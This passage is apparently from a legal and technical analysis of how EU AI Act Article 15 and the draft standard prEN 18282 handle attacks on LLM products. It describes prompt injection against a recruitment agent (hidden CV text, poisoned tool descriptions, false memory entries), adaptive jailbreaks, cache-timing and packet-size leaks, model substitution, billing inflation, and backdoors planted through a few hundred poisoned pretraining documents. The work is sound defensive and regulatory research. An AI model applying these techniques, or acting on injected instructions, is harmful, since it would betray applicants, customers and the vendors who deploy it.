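The third sentence requires these measures to address the four threats named earlier (data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, and confidentiality attacks) and also "model flaws". That last item is odd in a list of attacks, because a flaw is a weakness that an attack might use. If the term includes a model's inability to separate instructions from data, the list covers prompt injection even if "adversarial examples" does not. But almost every attack on a model uses some flaw in it, so a court might reject such a broad reading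 because it would make most of the list redundant.

### Six hard cases for a recruitment agent

Suppose the vendor turns its recruitment assistant into an agent that ranks CVs, checks references, keeps notes on earlier decisions and works with other companies' scheduling agents to arrange interviews. It is a high-risk system, and in this example Article 15 already applies.

The sentence hidden in a CV is the easiest case. An outsider uses an input to change the ranking, which is what "adversarial examples" describes in Article 15. The resulting ranking is wrong because the system is meant to rank people by their suitability for the job, though a vendor might object that the model made no mistake because it did what the text told it to do. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) treats the attack the same way. Its compliance checklist for Article 15 covers "adversarial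 examples and white-fonting attacks" (the latter use white text on a white background) in a single question.

A jailbreak by the recruiter is harder to classify. Suppose the vendor has forbidden the agent to rank applicants by age, and a recruiter gets it to do so anyway. The recruiter is allowed to use the agent but not to remove its limits, so the broad reading of "unauthorised" fits. It is less clear that the recruiter is a third party, since they work for the vendor's customer. AESIA's guide supports including such users, and Nolte and colleagues also place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. A court could still decide that "third parties" excludes the people the system was built for.

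The answer could also depend on the recruiter's technique. Some jailbreaks add a string of characters, found by an optimisation program, to an ordinary request. This closely resembles an adversarial example in image recognition, where slight noise changes the result. In the original evaluation by Zou and colleagues, strings produced on open models worked on GPT-3.5 in 86.6% of cases and on GPT-4 in 46.9%.

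A recruiter can also simply argue with the agent. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Gardhouse and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that users can easily manipulate an agent's decisions. Such persuasion looks much less like an adversarial example, but it can produce the same forbidden ranking.

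The attacker can also put the instruction in a tool's description instead of a CV. Each tool an agent can use comes with a description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does, and a malicious supplier can write instructions into it. Such a description fits "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It is not model poisoning, because nobody trained the description and so it is not a "pre-trained component". The practical difficulty is that the supplier can change the description after the vendor has tested the agent. Paragraph 1 deals with this in principle by requiring consistent cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle.

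An applicant might also get the agent to save a false note in its memory, such as that the employer always prefers graduates of a certain school, and the note would influence rankings for months. The effect resembles that of poisoned training data, but the article limits data poisoning to "the training data set", and the agent does not train on its notes. The note still counts as an input each time the agent reads it. Paragraph 4 has a rule for systems that keep learning after they are sold, but it covers biased outputs that return as inputs, not notes planted by an outsider.

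Suppose another company's scheduling agent sends the recruitment agent an instruction to forward all applicants' phone numbers. If someone hijacked the scheduling agent to send it, paragraph 5 applies, because it covers third-party attempts however they reach the system. If the scheduling agent malfunctioned without an attacker, only paragraph 4 can apply. Gardhouse and colleagues think paragraph 4 could be read to require resilience in such settings, but they note that its examples of suitable measures are backup and fail-safe plans. A backup plan does not stop an agent from acting on a message that looks normal. The vendor might not know at first which case it faces, because the message could be the same in both.

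Harm built from individually harmless steps fits the list worst. The recruitment agent might export a contact list to a spreadsheet, share the spreadsheet with a calendar service, and then give an outside company access to the calendar. Each step could be part of its normal work, but together they disclose the applicants' data. If a hidden sentence started the sequence, the law can treat that sentence as an attack. But if an authorised user requested the steps one at a time, no single input was designed to cause a mistake, and the agent carried out each step correctly.

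The user could also be the attacker. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group, most likely Chinese and state-sponsored, reportedly used agents based on Claude. Article 15(5) does not fit this case because it protects a system from outsiders, and here the people controlling the system used it against others.

### Does the list suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the list in Article 15(5) is "not well-suited to AI agents". The list covers tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points in development and use, but an attack on an agent can develop over a long period, through many actions that each look innocent. Their example is a hijacked financial or health adviser that keeps offering sensible suggestions but gradually steers the user through what it emphasises and how it presents the options. Content filters and refusals would not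 stop this, because they work best on single harmful requests.

Legally, though, a vendor could not defend itself just by showing that an attack is missing from the list in Article 15(5). The first sentence of that paragraph applies to any attempt by an unauthorised third party to change how the system is used, whatever the technique. The third sentence lists what technical solutions "shall include", which implies that they may need to include more. Recital 77 introduces its examples with "such as", and AESIA tells providers not to treat its own catalogue of threats as exhaustive. Nolte and colleagues also regard the Article 15 list as non-exhaustive, and Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept that the article is broad enough for many forms of manipulation.

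Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which under the Act's definition can arise from interaction with other AI systems. That would include the message from the scheduling agent. However, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information.

In practice, the criticism is stronger than the reply, because vendors and inspectors need a starting point and the list is the obvious one. AESIA's overview of the main threats includes poisoning, evasion, extraction, side channels, supply-chain attacks and denial of service, but has no entry for prompt injection. Evasion could include it, since AESIA describes evasion as getting the system to make incorrect predictions. But a small vendor could still work through the guide without considering that an applicant might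 write instructions to the agent, and so do nothing about an attack that the law would cover.

### What the draft standard and OWASP's agent list add

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18282 largely closes this naming gap by defining both forms of prompt injection, so nobody needs to argue about whether a hidden sentence caused a "mistake". Its definition of direct injection is broad enough to cover most jailbreaks. In indirect injection, an attacker embeds instructions in data that the system processes later, such as a document or a web page, to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use".

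The draft defines adversarial examples much more narrowly than the AI Act does. It describes them as inputs with "a small perturbation" compared with typical ones, and its example is noise added to an image. A sentence added to a CV might count as a small perturbation, but a web page that an attacker wrote from scratch would not. If inspectors used this definition to interpret the Act, the third item on the Act's list would become less useful against prompt injection. The draft's definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

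OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications has separate entries for several attacks that the Act can cover only as inputs. The table shows the closest match for each of the six cases.

| Attack on the recruitment agent | Closest item in Article 15(5) | Closest definition in draft prEN 18282 | Closest entry in OWASP's agent list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence hidden in a CV | Adversarial examples | Indirect prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
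| Jailbreak by the recruiter | Adversarial examples, if the recruiter is a third party | Direct prompt injection | No separate entry |
| Poisoned tool description | Adversarial examples | Indirect prompt injection | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| False entry in memory | Adversarial examples | Data poisoning or indirect prompt injection | Memory and context poisoning |
| Instruction from another agent | Adversarial examples, if a person is behind it | Indirect prompt injection | Insecure inter-agent communication |
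| Harm from harmless steps | None | Prompt injection, only if someone planted instructions | Tool misuse and exploitation, in part |

The OWASP list also includes cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, and rogue agents, which depart from their intended behaviour. But like every threat catalogue, it names threats without requiring defences against them. Nannini and colleagues found that the list appeared after the drafting cycle of the European standard prEN 18282 and that the working documents of January 2026 did not yet reflect it.

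The draft covers each attack the Act lists in several parts, from prevention to control, but gives threats to generative AI a single undivided clause. That clause starts on page 35, one page before the chapter on testing, so the attacks that matter most for LLM products get much less space than data poisoning, which takes up more than two pages. A short clause can still cover a lot if it refers back to measures described earlier.

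### Why passing a test proves little

If the standard is final and the vendor has to show that its agent withstands hidden instructions, the usual method is a benchmark, which measures how many of a fixed set of attacks succeed. In the InjecAgent benchmark, 24% of attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. Fixed sets tend to make a defence look better than it is, because nobody adapts the attacks to the defence.

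Zhou and colleagues report two studies that did change them. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection and adapted their attacks to each one. They bypassed all eight, with success rates above 50% in every case. Nasr and colleagues ran the study of twelve defences mentioned earlier, in which most fell to more than 90% of attacks. It covered jailbreaks as well as injection and used four ways of improving an attack:

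- gradient descent, which uses the model's internal calculations to find more effective text;
- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the attempts that worked;
- random search;
- human testers.

Both studies date from 2025, and developers have since released more capable models. The percentages apply to particular combinations of model and defence, so they do not show how well an agent built on a late-2026 model would resist attack. But the underlying weakness remains. Zhou and colleagues, who searched for research up to June 2026, still found nothing in current models that enforces the border between instructions and data.

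Most of the defences that failed rely on a model to recognise the attack, either the protected model itself or a second one that checks its inputs and outputs. An attacker can then target the check as well as the model. Such defences can still be useful. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs against written rules. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across the forbidden topics. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of normal traffic and needed 23.7% more computing. This is good evidence that a developer can make jailbreaks much harder to find. It is weak evidence about prompt injection, where the planted instruction may ask for something as ordinary as forwarding an e-mail.

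Vendors have few well-tested defences to choose from. Of the 20 defences of model behaviour that Zhou and colleagues examined, five had a full adaptive evaluation, seven had a partial one and eight had none. Vendors also cannot apply many of these defences themselves. The instruction hierarchy, StruQ and SecAlign all require retraining the model, which only its developer can do, but the duty in Article 15 falls on the provider of the finished system.

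The draft standard could improve or worsen this, depending on what it tells testers to assume about the attacker's knowledge. If a vendor may assume that the attacker has never seen its defence, some of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke could probably pass. Zhou and colleagues instead recommend assuming that the attacker knows the defence fully, and stating in the report how much computing and how many attempts the attack used.

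Even a good test needs a pass mark, and a low success rate per attack can still leave a high overall risk. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If an agent resists 99% of injections, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one success. The exact figure would differ in practice because real attempts are not fully independent. But anyone can send an e-mail assistant 100 messages, and one success may be enough to steal a document.

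### Limiting what an agent can do

Some developers limit what a model can do if it follows hidden instructions, because nobody can be sure that it will resist them. CaMeL, one such design, uses two models. If a manager asks an office assistant to send Anna the notes of yesterday's meeting, a privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the notes, look up Anna's address and send the e-mail. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If a step requires reading the notes, a second, quarantined model reads them, but it cannot choose any tools. An instruction in the notes to write to someone else cannot add a step to the program.

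Progent, a simpler design, checks every tool call against detailed permission rules. IsolateGPT, also simpler, runs each third-party app separately and passes all communication between apps through a central hub, which also limits what a malicious tool can reach. Vendors can add all of these designs to a commercial model without its developer's help, and the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

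Such designs are less flexible. According to Zhou and colleagues, they cannot express tasks in which untrusted content must determine the next steps. A company could not tell an assistant built this way to read a customer's e-mail and do whatever the customer reasonably asks, which is the sort of work companies buy agents to do. A vendor can let a person approve each unplanned step, but then the agent saves less time.

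These designs do not prevent manipulation of the model's judgment. In CV screening, the model has to read the CV to assess it, and a hidden sentence can raise the score without calling any tool. RobustRAG, a design for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, processes each passage separately and combines the answers, so that a few corrupted passages cannot change the result. But a CV is often the only source on an applicant, which leaves no other documents to counter a corrupted one. The vendor can remove text that a human reader would not see, which stops white-fonting but not an instruction in visible small print. Restricting a hijacked recruitment agent's tools would stop it from sending out applicants' data, but an instruction in a CV could still change the ranking.

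Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard for Article 15 must address privileges in the design of any agent that uses tools, and that the limits should be enforced outside the generative model. The Act's wording supports this, since limiting privileges is a way to "control for" an attack. Such a requirement would also be easier to verify than resistance to injection. An inspector could check which tools the agent can use after reading untrusted text, and whether software outside the model blocks the rest, without measuring how often attacks succeed.

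A standard probably could not prescribe CaMeL or any other single design, because some legitimate products would not work with it. The draft already allows alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable. It also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, and a vendor could argue that those standards should cover access rights to a mailbox. A more workable rule would require a person or software outside the model to approve any step that sends data out, spends money or deletes files if untrusted content can influence that step.

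A rule like this would help most with products such as the office e-mail assistant, where the main danger is what the agent does with its tools, but Article 15 usually does not apply to those products. It does apply to CV screening, where the main danger is a distorted judgement, and developers have no comparable safeguard against that.

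## Attacks on the service around the model: leaks between customers, substituted models and false bills

Some attacks on an LLM product work even when the model functions correctly. One customer can learn what another on the same servers asked, and an eavesdropper can guess the topic of an encrypted chat. The supplier can also cheat, by substituting a cheaper model for the one it sells or by billing for text the model never produced. Existing rules cover leaks, at least in general terms. Cheating by the supplier is the clearest naming gap, since no framework that Zhou and colleagues rated requires a way for customers to check the model or the bill.

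### Leaks through shared servers

An LLM must process the whole prompt before it starts to answer, and many prompts begin with the same text, such as a vendor's system prompt. Servers therefore store the intermediate results for that text in a "KV cache" and reuse them when a later prompt starts the same way, which saves computation and lets the answer start sooner. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can test guesses about another customer's prompt by sending them and timing the answers. If an answer starts quickly, someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

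Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this leak in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token arrived. The researchers compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

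Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI did so for a model that turns text into numbers for search, but kept the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini within each customer's organisation. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues notified them, so the count is out of date.

Providers share caches between users because it makes their services faster. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) analysed a set of chatbot conversations in which cache reuse reached 25.49% between users, compared with 7.06% within one user's own prompts. Giving each user a separate cache increased the time to the first token by 2.3–8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3–38.9% on one with 70 billion.

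According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the leak occurs because the cache looks up entries by their text alone, regardless of which customer created them. Adding the customer's verified identity to the lookup prevents the leak. An inspector could check this protection by reading the server's configuration or repeating the audit that Gu and colleagues designed, so it is far easier to verify than resistance to prompt injection.

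Hiding the response time of cached prompts would not be enough to prevent leaks between customers. Servers process requests from several customers together, and when one request skips some work, the others in the queue also finish sooner. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) shows that an observer can detect this saving by timing a different request that never contained the cached text. The method works only if no other customer's request arrives in a short window around the measurement, which limits it on busy servers. It would still be better for a standard to require separate caches than hidden response times.

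### Leaks through encrypted traffic

Encryption hides a message's content but not its length. Under TLS, the usual encryption protocol, an encrypted packet is as long as the original text plus a constant. Most chat services send an answer piece by piece while the model writes it, so an internet provider or the operator of a café's wifi can observe the size and timing of each packet. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Weiss and colleagues used packet lengths to reconstruct 29% of commercial assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%.

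In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an observer could recognise one sensitive topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeated each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the packets. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimate that an observer could pick out a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with practically no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic. The estimate extrapolates from a much smaller test set, and real traffic would be more varied.

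After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text to the packets. In a test on one model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably not a practical risk with current techniques, but they expect attackers to improve with more data.

Both leaks fall under the "confidentiality attacks" in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The main problem is that the duty under Article 15 falls on the vendor of, for example, a recruitment assistant, while the company that runs the servers controls the cache and the packets. If that company develops a model with systemic risk, its security duties centre on protecting the model rather than stopping one customer's prompts from leaking to another. Data protection law may fill part of this gap.

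### What service integrity requires

Security research usually treats the supplier as the victim or the defender. Zhou and colleagues add the possibility that the supplier is dishonest, and define service integrity by two conditions that must hold for every request *x* in the customer's workload *X*:

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*<sup>∗</sup>(*x*)) ≤ *ε*  and  *c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*))

The condition on the left concerns the output. Because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, a single answer says little about which model wrote it. The definition therefore compares whole distributions, meaning how likely each possible output is:

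- *M*<sup>∗</sup> is the model the customer contracted for, and *M*<sup>∗</sup>(*x*) is the distribution of its outputs for request *x*.
- *S* is whatever actually serves the request, and *S*(*x*) is the distribution of its outputs. Both distributions include hidden reasoning and assume the published settings.
- *D* is a measure of the distance between two distributions, which the contract should specify.
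- *ε* is the largest distance allowed. It is above zero because the same model gives slightly different results on different chips.

In the billing condition on the right, *τ*<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*) is the number of tokens the service actually uses for the request, *π* is the published price function, and *c*(*S*, *x*) is the amount the supplier charges.

A contract that only names a model sets neither *D* nor *ε*, so if the supplier runs a compressed version to save money, the two sides can argue about whether it is still the same model. A precise contract or standard would have to set both.

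### Testing which model answered

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for the output condition. The customer sends each prompt about ten times to both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers. The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the share of positions at which their characters match.

Let *a* be the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, *b* the average between two answers from the service, and *m* the average between one answer from each. The test calculates *a* + *b* − 2*m*, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy. If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If answers agree at 40% of positions when they come from the same source but only 30% when they come from different sources, the result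 is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester repeats the calculation many times with two samples from the trusted copy and counts how often the result is at least as large.

In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median success rate of 77.4%. It detected every swap between different models, except those within Meta's Llama family, such as between a large and a small Llama 3.1, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

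The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a combination of one provider and one model, from nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, and each test cost less than $1. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Compression, a watermark or a software fault can also change outputs, so these results do not prove fraud, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would have this effect. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed; the researchers disclose this and state that the tested companies learned nothing about the work in advance.

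Customers of closed models such as GPT-5 cannot check the weights, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer does not offer them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three of them on eight models each, using a program that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. When tested on endpoints whose models were known, the program wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones and missed 5% of the substitutes, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain that many failures.

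Even a correct fingerprint does not guarantee the expected service. The program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on Google's own service to about 37% at the resellers. The researchers could not establish the cause. For a customer who relies on the answers, the drop matters more than the name of the model. Under Zhou and colleagues' output condition, both a substituted model and a drop like this would be violations.

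Partial substitution is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing a model altogether from "routing dilution". In routing dilution, a gateway (a service that passes requests on to several developers' models) sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Gao and colleagues measure the discrepancy as a squared distance, so it shrinks with the square of the share of requests diverted. If a gateway diverts one request in ten, the true discrepancy is a hundredth of what full substitution would produce, and a test with ten answers per prompt could easily miss it.

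### Bills that customers cannot check

Customers can check part of a bill themselves. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculated the expected charge for each request as

(*n*<sub>in</sub> − *n*<sub>cached</sub>) × *p*<sub>in</sub> + *n*<sub>cached</sub> × *p*<sub>cached</sub> + *n*<sub>out</sub> × *p*<sub>out</sub>

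where *n* is a number of tokens and *p* the published price per token for new input, cached input and output. Cached input usually costs less, so a gateway that ignores the discount overcharges. At ten commercial gateways, the researchers found silent model substitutions and charges that departed from the announced prices.

This calculation stops working with reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Most major providers hide these steps or show only a summary, but bill for them as output. In a real request that *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reproduces, the model used 2,624 reasoning tokens for an answer of 326 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, an honest bill for the output would be 2.95 cents. A dishonest provider could nearly double it in two ways:

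| Provider's conduct | Reasoning tokens generated | Reasoning tokens billed | Visible answer tokens | Charge for output | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2,624 | 2,624 | 326 | 2.95 cents | None |
| Reports a false count | 2,624 | 5,248 | 326 | 5.57 cents | Bill |
| Adds useless reasoning | 5,248 | 5,248 | 326 | 5.57 cents | Output |

The customer sees the same answer in all three cases and can count only 326 tokens, about 11% of the honest total. Across a million such requests, the overcharge would come to $26,240. The definition needs both conditions because a provider that pads the hidden reasoning charges the correct price for tokens the model really generated, so checking the bill against the provider's records would find nothing wrong.

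Researchers have proposed audits of hidden tokens, but these depend on information from the provider. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, examined three such audits and found that, in the most permissive case, a provider could raise an honest $100 bill to about $1,569 without detection. They conclude that reliable billing requires evidence the provider does not control.

A provider can also lengthen the visible answer, for instance by adding a hidden instruction to explain everything in detail. The customer then receives the right model and an accurate token count but pays for text they didn't request. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that needs no trusted copy of the model. The customer asks each question once normally and once with a request for a longer answer. If the provider has already stretched the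 normal answer, the request adds much less length than it otherwise would.

The test flagged seven of 15 commercial services that offer GPT models, but Chen and colleagues stress that this does not prove manipulation. None of the four services advertising the older GPT-4o mini triggered an alarm, so all seven alarms came from the other 11. Because the researchers calibrated the test on small open models, some alarms may reflect how newer GPT models respond to such requests rather than anything the providers did.

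### Why the rules miss the supplier

The frameworks' provisions on tampered components do not cover substituted models or inflated bills, because a cheaper model supplied in place of the advertised one contains nothing malicious, and an inflated bill involves no component.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not cover model substitution either. Suppose the recruitment vendor buys its model through a gateway, which secretly switches to a cheaper one. On the broad reading of the article, the gateway is an unauthorised third party. But the article also requires the third party to exploit a vulnerability, and the gateway does not, because the vendor has asked it to answer requests and it answers them with a different model.

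The substitution still affects security. If the vendor tested its assistant against hidden instructions with one model, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave with another. Zhang and colleagues used a jailbreak method called FlipAttack on Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored the answers, with higher scores for more harmful ones. On one benchmark, Google's own service scored 0.90 and the three resellers about 0.67. A company that ran its safety tests through one of these resellers would have underestimated the risk of the official model.

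A drafter could close the naming gap with one sentence requiring suppliers to prove which model they run and how many tokens it uses. A verification gap would remain, because the available methods of proof differ greatly in practicality. zkLLM, which produces a mathematical proof of each answer, takes up to 15 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running, is much closer to practical use. Zhou and colleagues report that the protected mode it requires slows most requests by less than 7% on one type of Nvidia chip.

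Customers cannot introduce either method on their own. None of the ten cryptographic or hardware protections covered in the review works against a dishonest provider without that provider's cooperation. This is a strong argument for a legal duty to cooperate, since dishonest providers have the least reason to do so voluntarily.

### Attacks that run up costs

The catalogues are ahead of the research on attacks that make a model do needless work at someone else's expense. In an attack called OverThink, text planted in a document makes a reasoning model use many more hidden tokens without changing its answer. Zhou and colleagues report slowdowns of up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another. An applicant could plant such text in a CV, and the recruitment vendor would pay for the extra tokens.

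OWASP lists such attacks as "unbounded consumption" and MITRE ATLAS lists them as "cost harvesting", but none of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed addresses them. Vendors still have ordinary precautions, such as caps on answer length or monthly spending. These limit the loss but don't stop the attack, and an attacker who uses up the monthly budget also shuts out legitimate users.

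The AI Act offers little help here. Article 15(5) protects a high-risk system's use, outputs and performance, so it could cover an attack that makes the recruitment assistant noticeably slower. But an attack that only raises the vendor's bill, with the same rankings at nearly the same speed, doesn't clearly change any of the three.

### How much research exists

Lawmakers and standards bodies draw on published research, and little of it concerns the service around the model. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, 53 (44.2%) deal with the model's behaviour, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Only 16 (13.3%) deal with service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. The true imbalance is probably larger, because the team included only a representative selection of studies on behaviour but tried to find every study on service integrity and cost.

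The review counts only two attack or measurement studies on providers that misreport what they serve. It misses the studies by Zhang, Lin and Hoque and their colleagues, which all appeared between March and May 2026, before its search ended in June. Research on dishonest providers is still scarce, but it is growing faster than the review suggests.

### Do contract and fraud law already cover this?

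A supplier that sells one model and delivers another breaks its contract, even if no AI rule mentions substitution. If it does so knowingly, it may also commit fraud. One could therefore argue that service integrity is a commercial matter that needs no security rule.

The law does offer a remedy, but a customer has to discover the breach before suing over it. In the billing example, the overcharge is less than three cents per request and leaves no trace in the answer. For an open model, a test like that of Gao and colleagues can show that the outputs differ, which may be enough for a contract claim if the contract defines the model precisely. The test cannot show intent, which a fraud case would normally require, and the supplier can blame a software fault. The customer has no independent evidence about hidden tokens.

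The customer also needs someone to sue. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow services. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper. Established cloud companies are easier to hold to account. A large customer can negotiate the right to inspect their records, but a small vendor that accepts standard terms usually cannot. Requiring suppliers to provide attestation or independent audits would give the small vendor the evidence it needs to use its existing remedies.

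## Poisoned data, altered models and copied models

Article 15(5) of the AI Act names data poisoning and model poisoning, so its wording leaves less room for argument about them than about prompt injection. But it is hard to verify that a model hasn't been poisoned, because a poisoned model can pass every ordinary test and misbehave only when its input contains a phrase the attacker chose. EU law also requires developers of the most capable models to protect the files that contain them, but a rival can still imitate a model by collecting its answers, and the rules on that are much weaker.

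### Where poison enters

Developers train LLMs largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of a representative training set. Later training stages use smaller datasets that developers control more closely, although outside contractors often supply part of the data.

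Unlike poisoning training data, poisoning retrieved documents does not change the model. If someone adds a false hiring policy to the files that a recruitment assistant searches, the assistant misjudges applicants only while that document is there. The employer can read the files, find out who added each one and delete the false one, but a document's influence can't be removed so simply from a model that has already trained on it.

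A vendor that runs its own copy of an open model also depends on other people's files. It downloads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and perhaps an adapter (a smaller file that adjusts the model for a task). Either may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model file can also carry malicious code that runs when the vendor's software loads it. Zhou and colleagues count planting either one as a typical aim of a supply-chain attacker. Security software can scan for malicious code, but a backdoor consists of weights that look like any others.

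### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a small fixed number of documents would be enough. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

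Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

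The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, after the trigger. A rise of more than 50 counted as a success, and with 250 or more documents the rise exceeded 200.

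The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

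However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model secretly send out data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through the later stages of training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant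 where the agent reads it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur on that company's computers without further action by the attacker.

The table shows the share of test tasks in which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
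| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt succeeds less often, but a widely used agent may encounter the same trigger many times. The rates in the table required about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command in 1.4% of tasks in a single training run, so the two studies do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. However, they show that developers cannot rely on later training with clean data to remove a backdoor. In the second study, the attack also succeeded more often on larger models, although even the largest was very small by commercial standards.

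### What a duty to detect poisoning can mean

Of the measures that Article 15(5) requires, from prevention to control, some are much easier to carry out against a backdoor than others.

Preventing poisoning means choosing sources carefully and filtering the text. If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of them, because removing 90% of 2,500 still leaves 250. The most effective documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues would also be hard for a filter to detect, because they were ordinary-looking prose, such as technical notes.

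Detection after training is harder still. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. On tasks without the trigger, poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. A tester who does not know the trigger has to guess it, and there are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case letters. A close guess usually fails too, because the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly behaved normally when given a similar trigger. Everyday triggers are easier to guess. The file-path backdoor worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so a tester who tried well-known company names might find it.

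A developer can search the training data for a backdoor's trigger, and test whether a repair has worked, only after someone discovers the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they could not say how long this would take in general.

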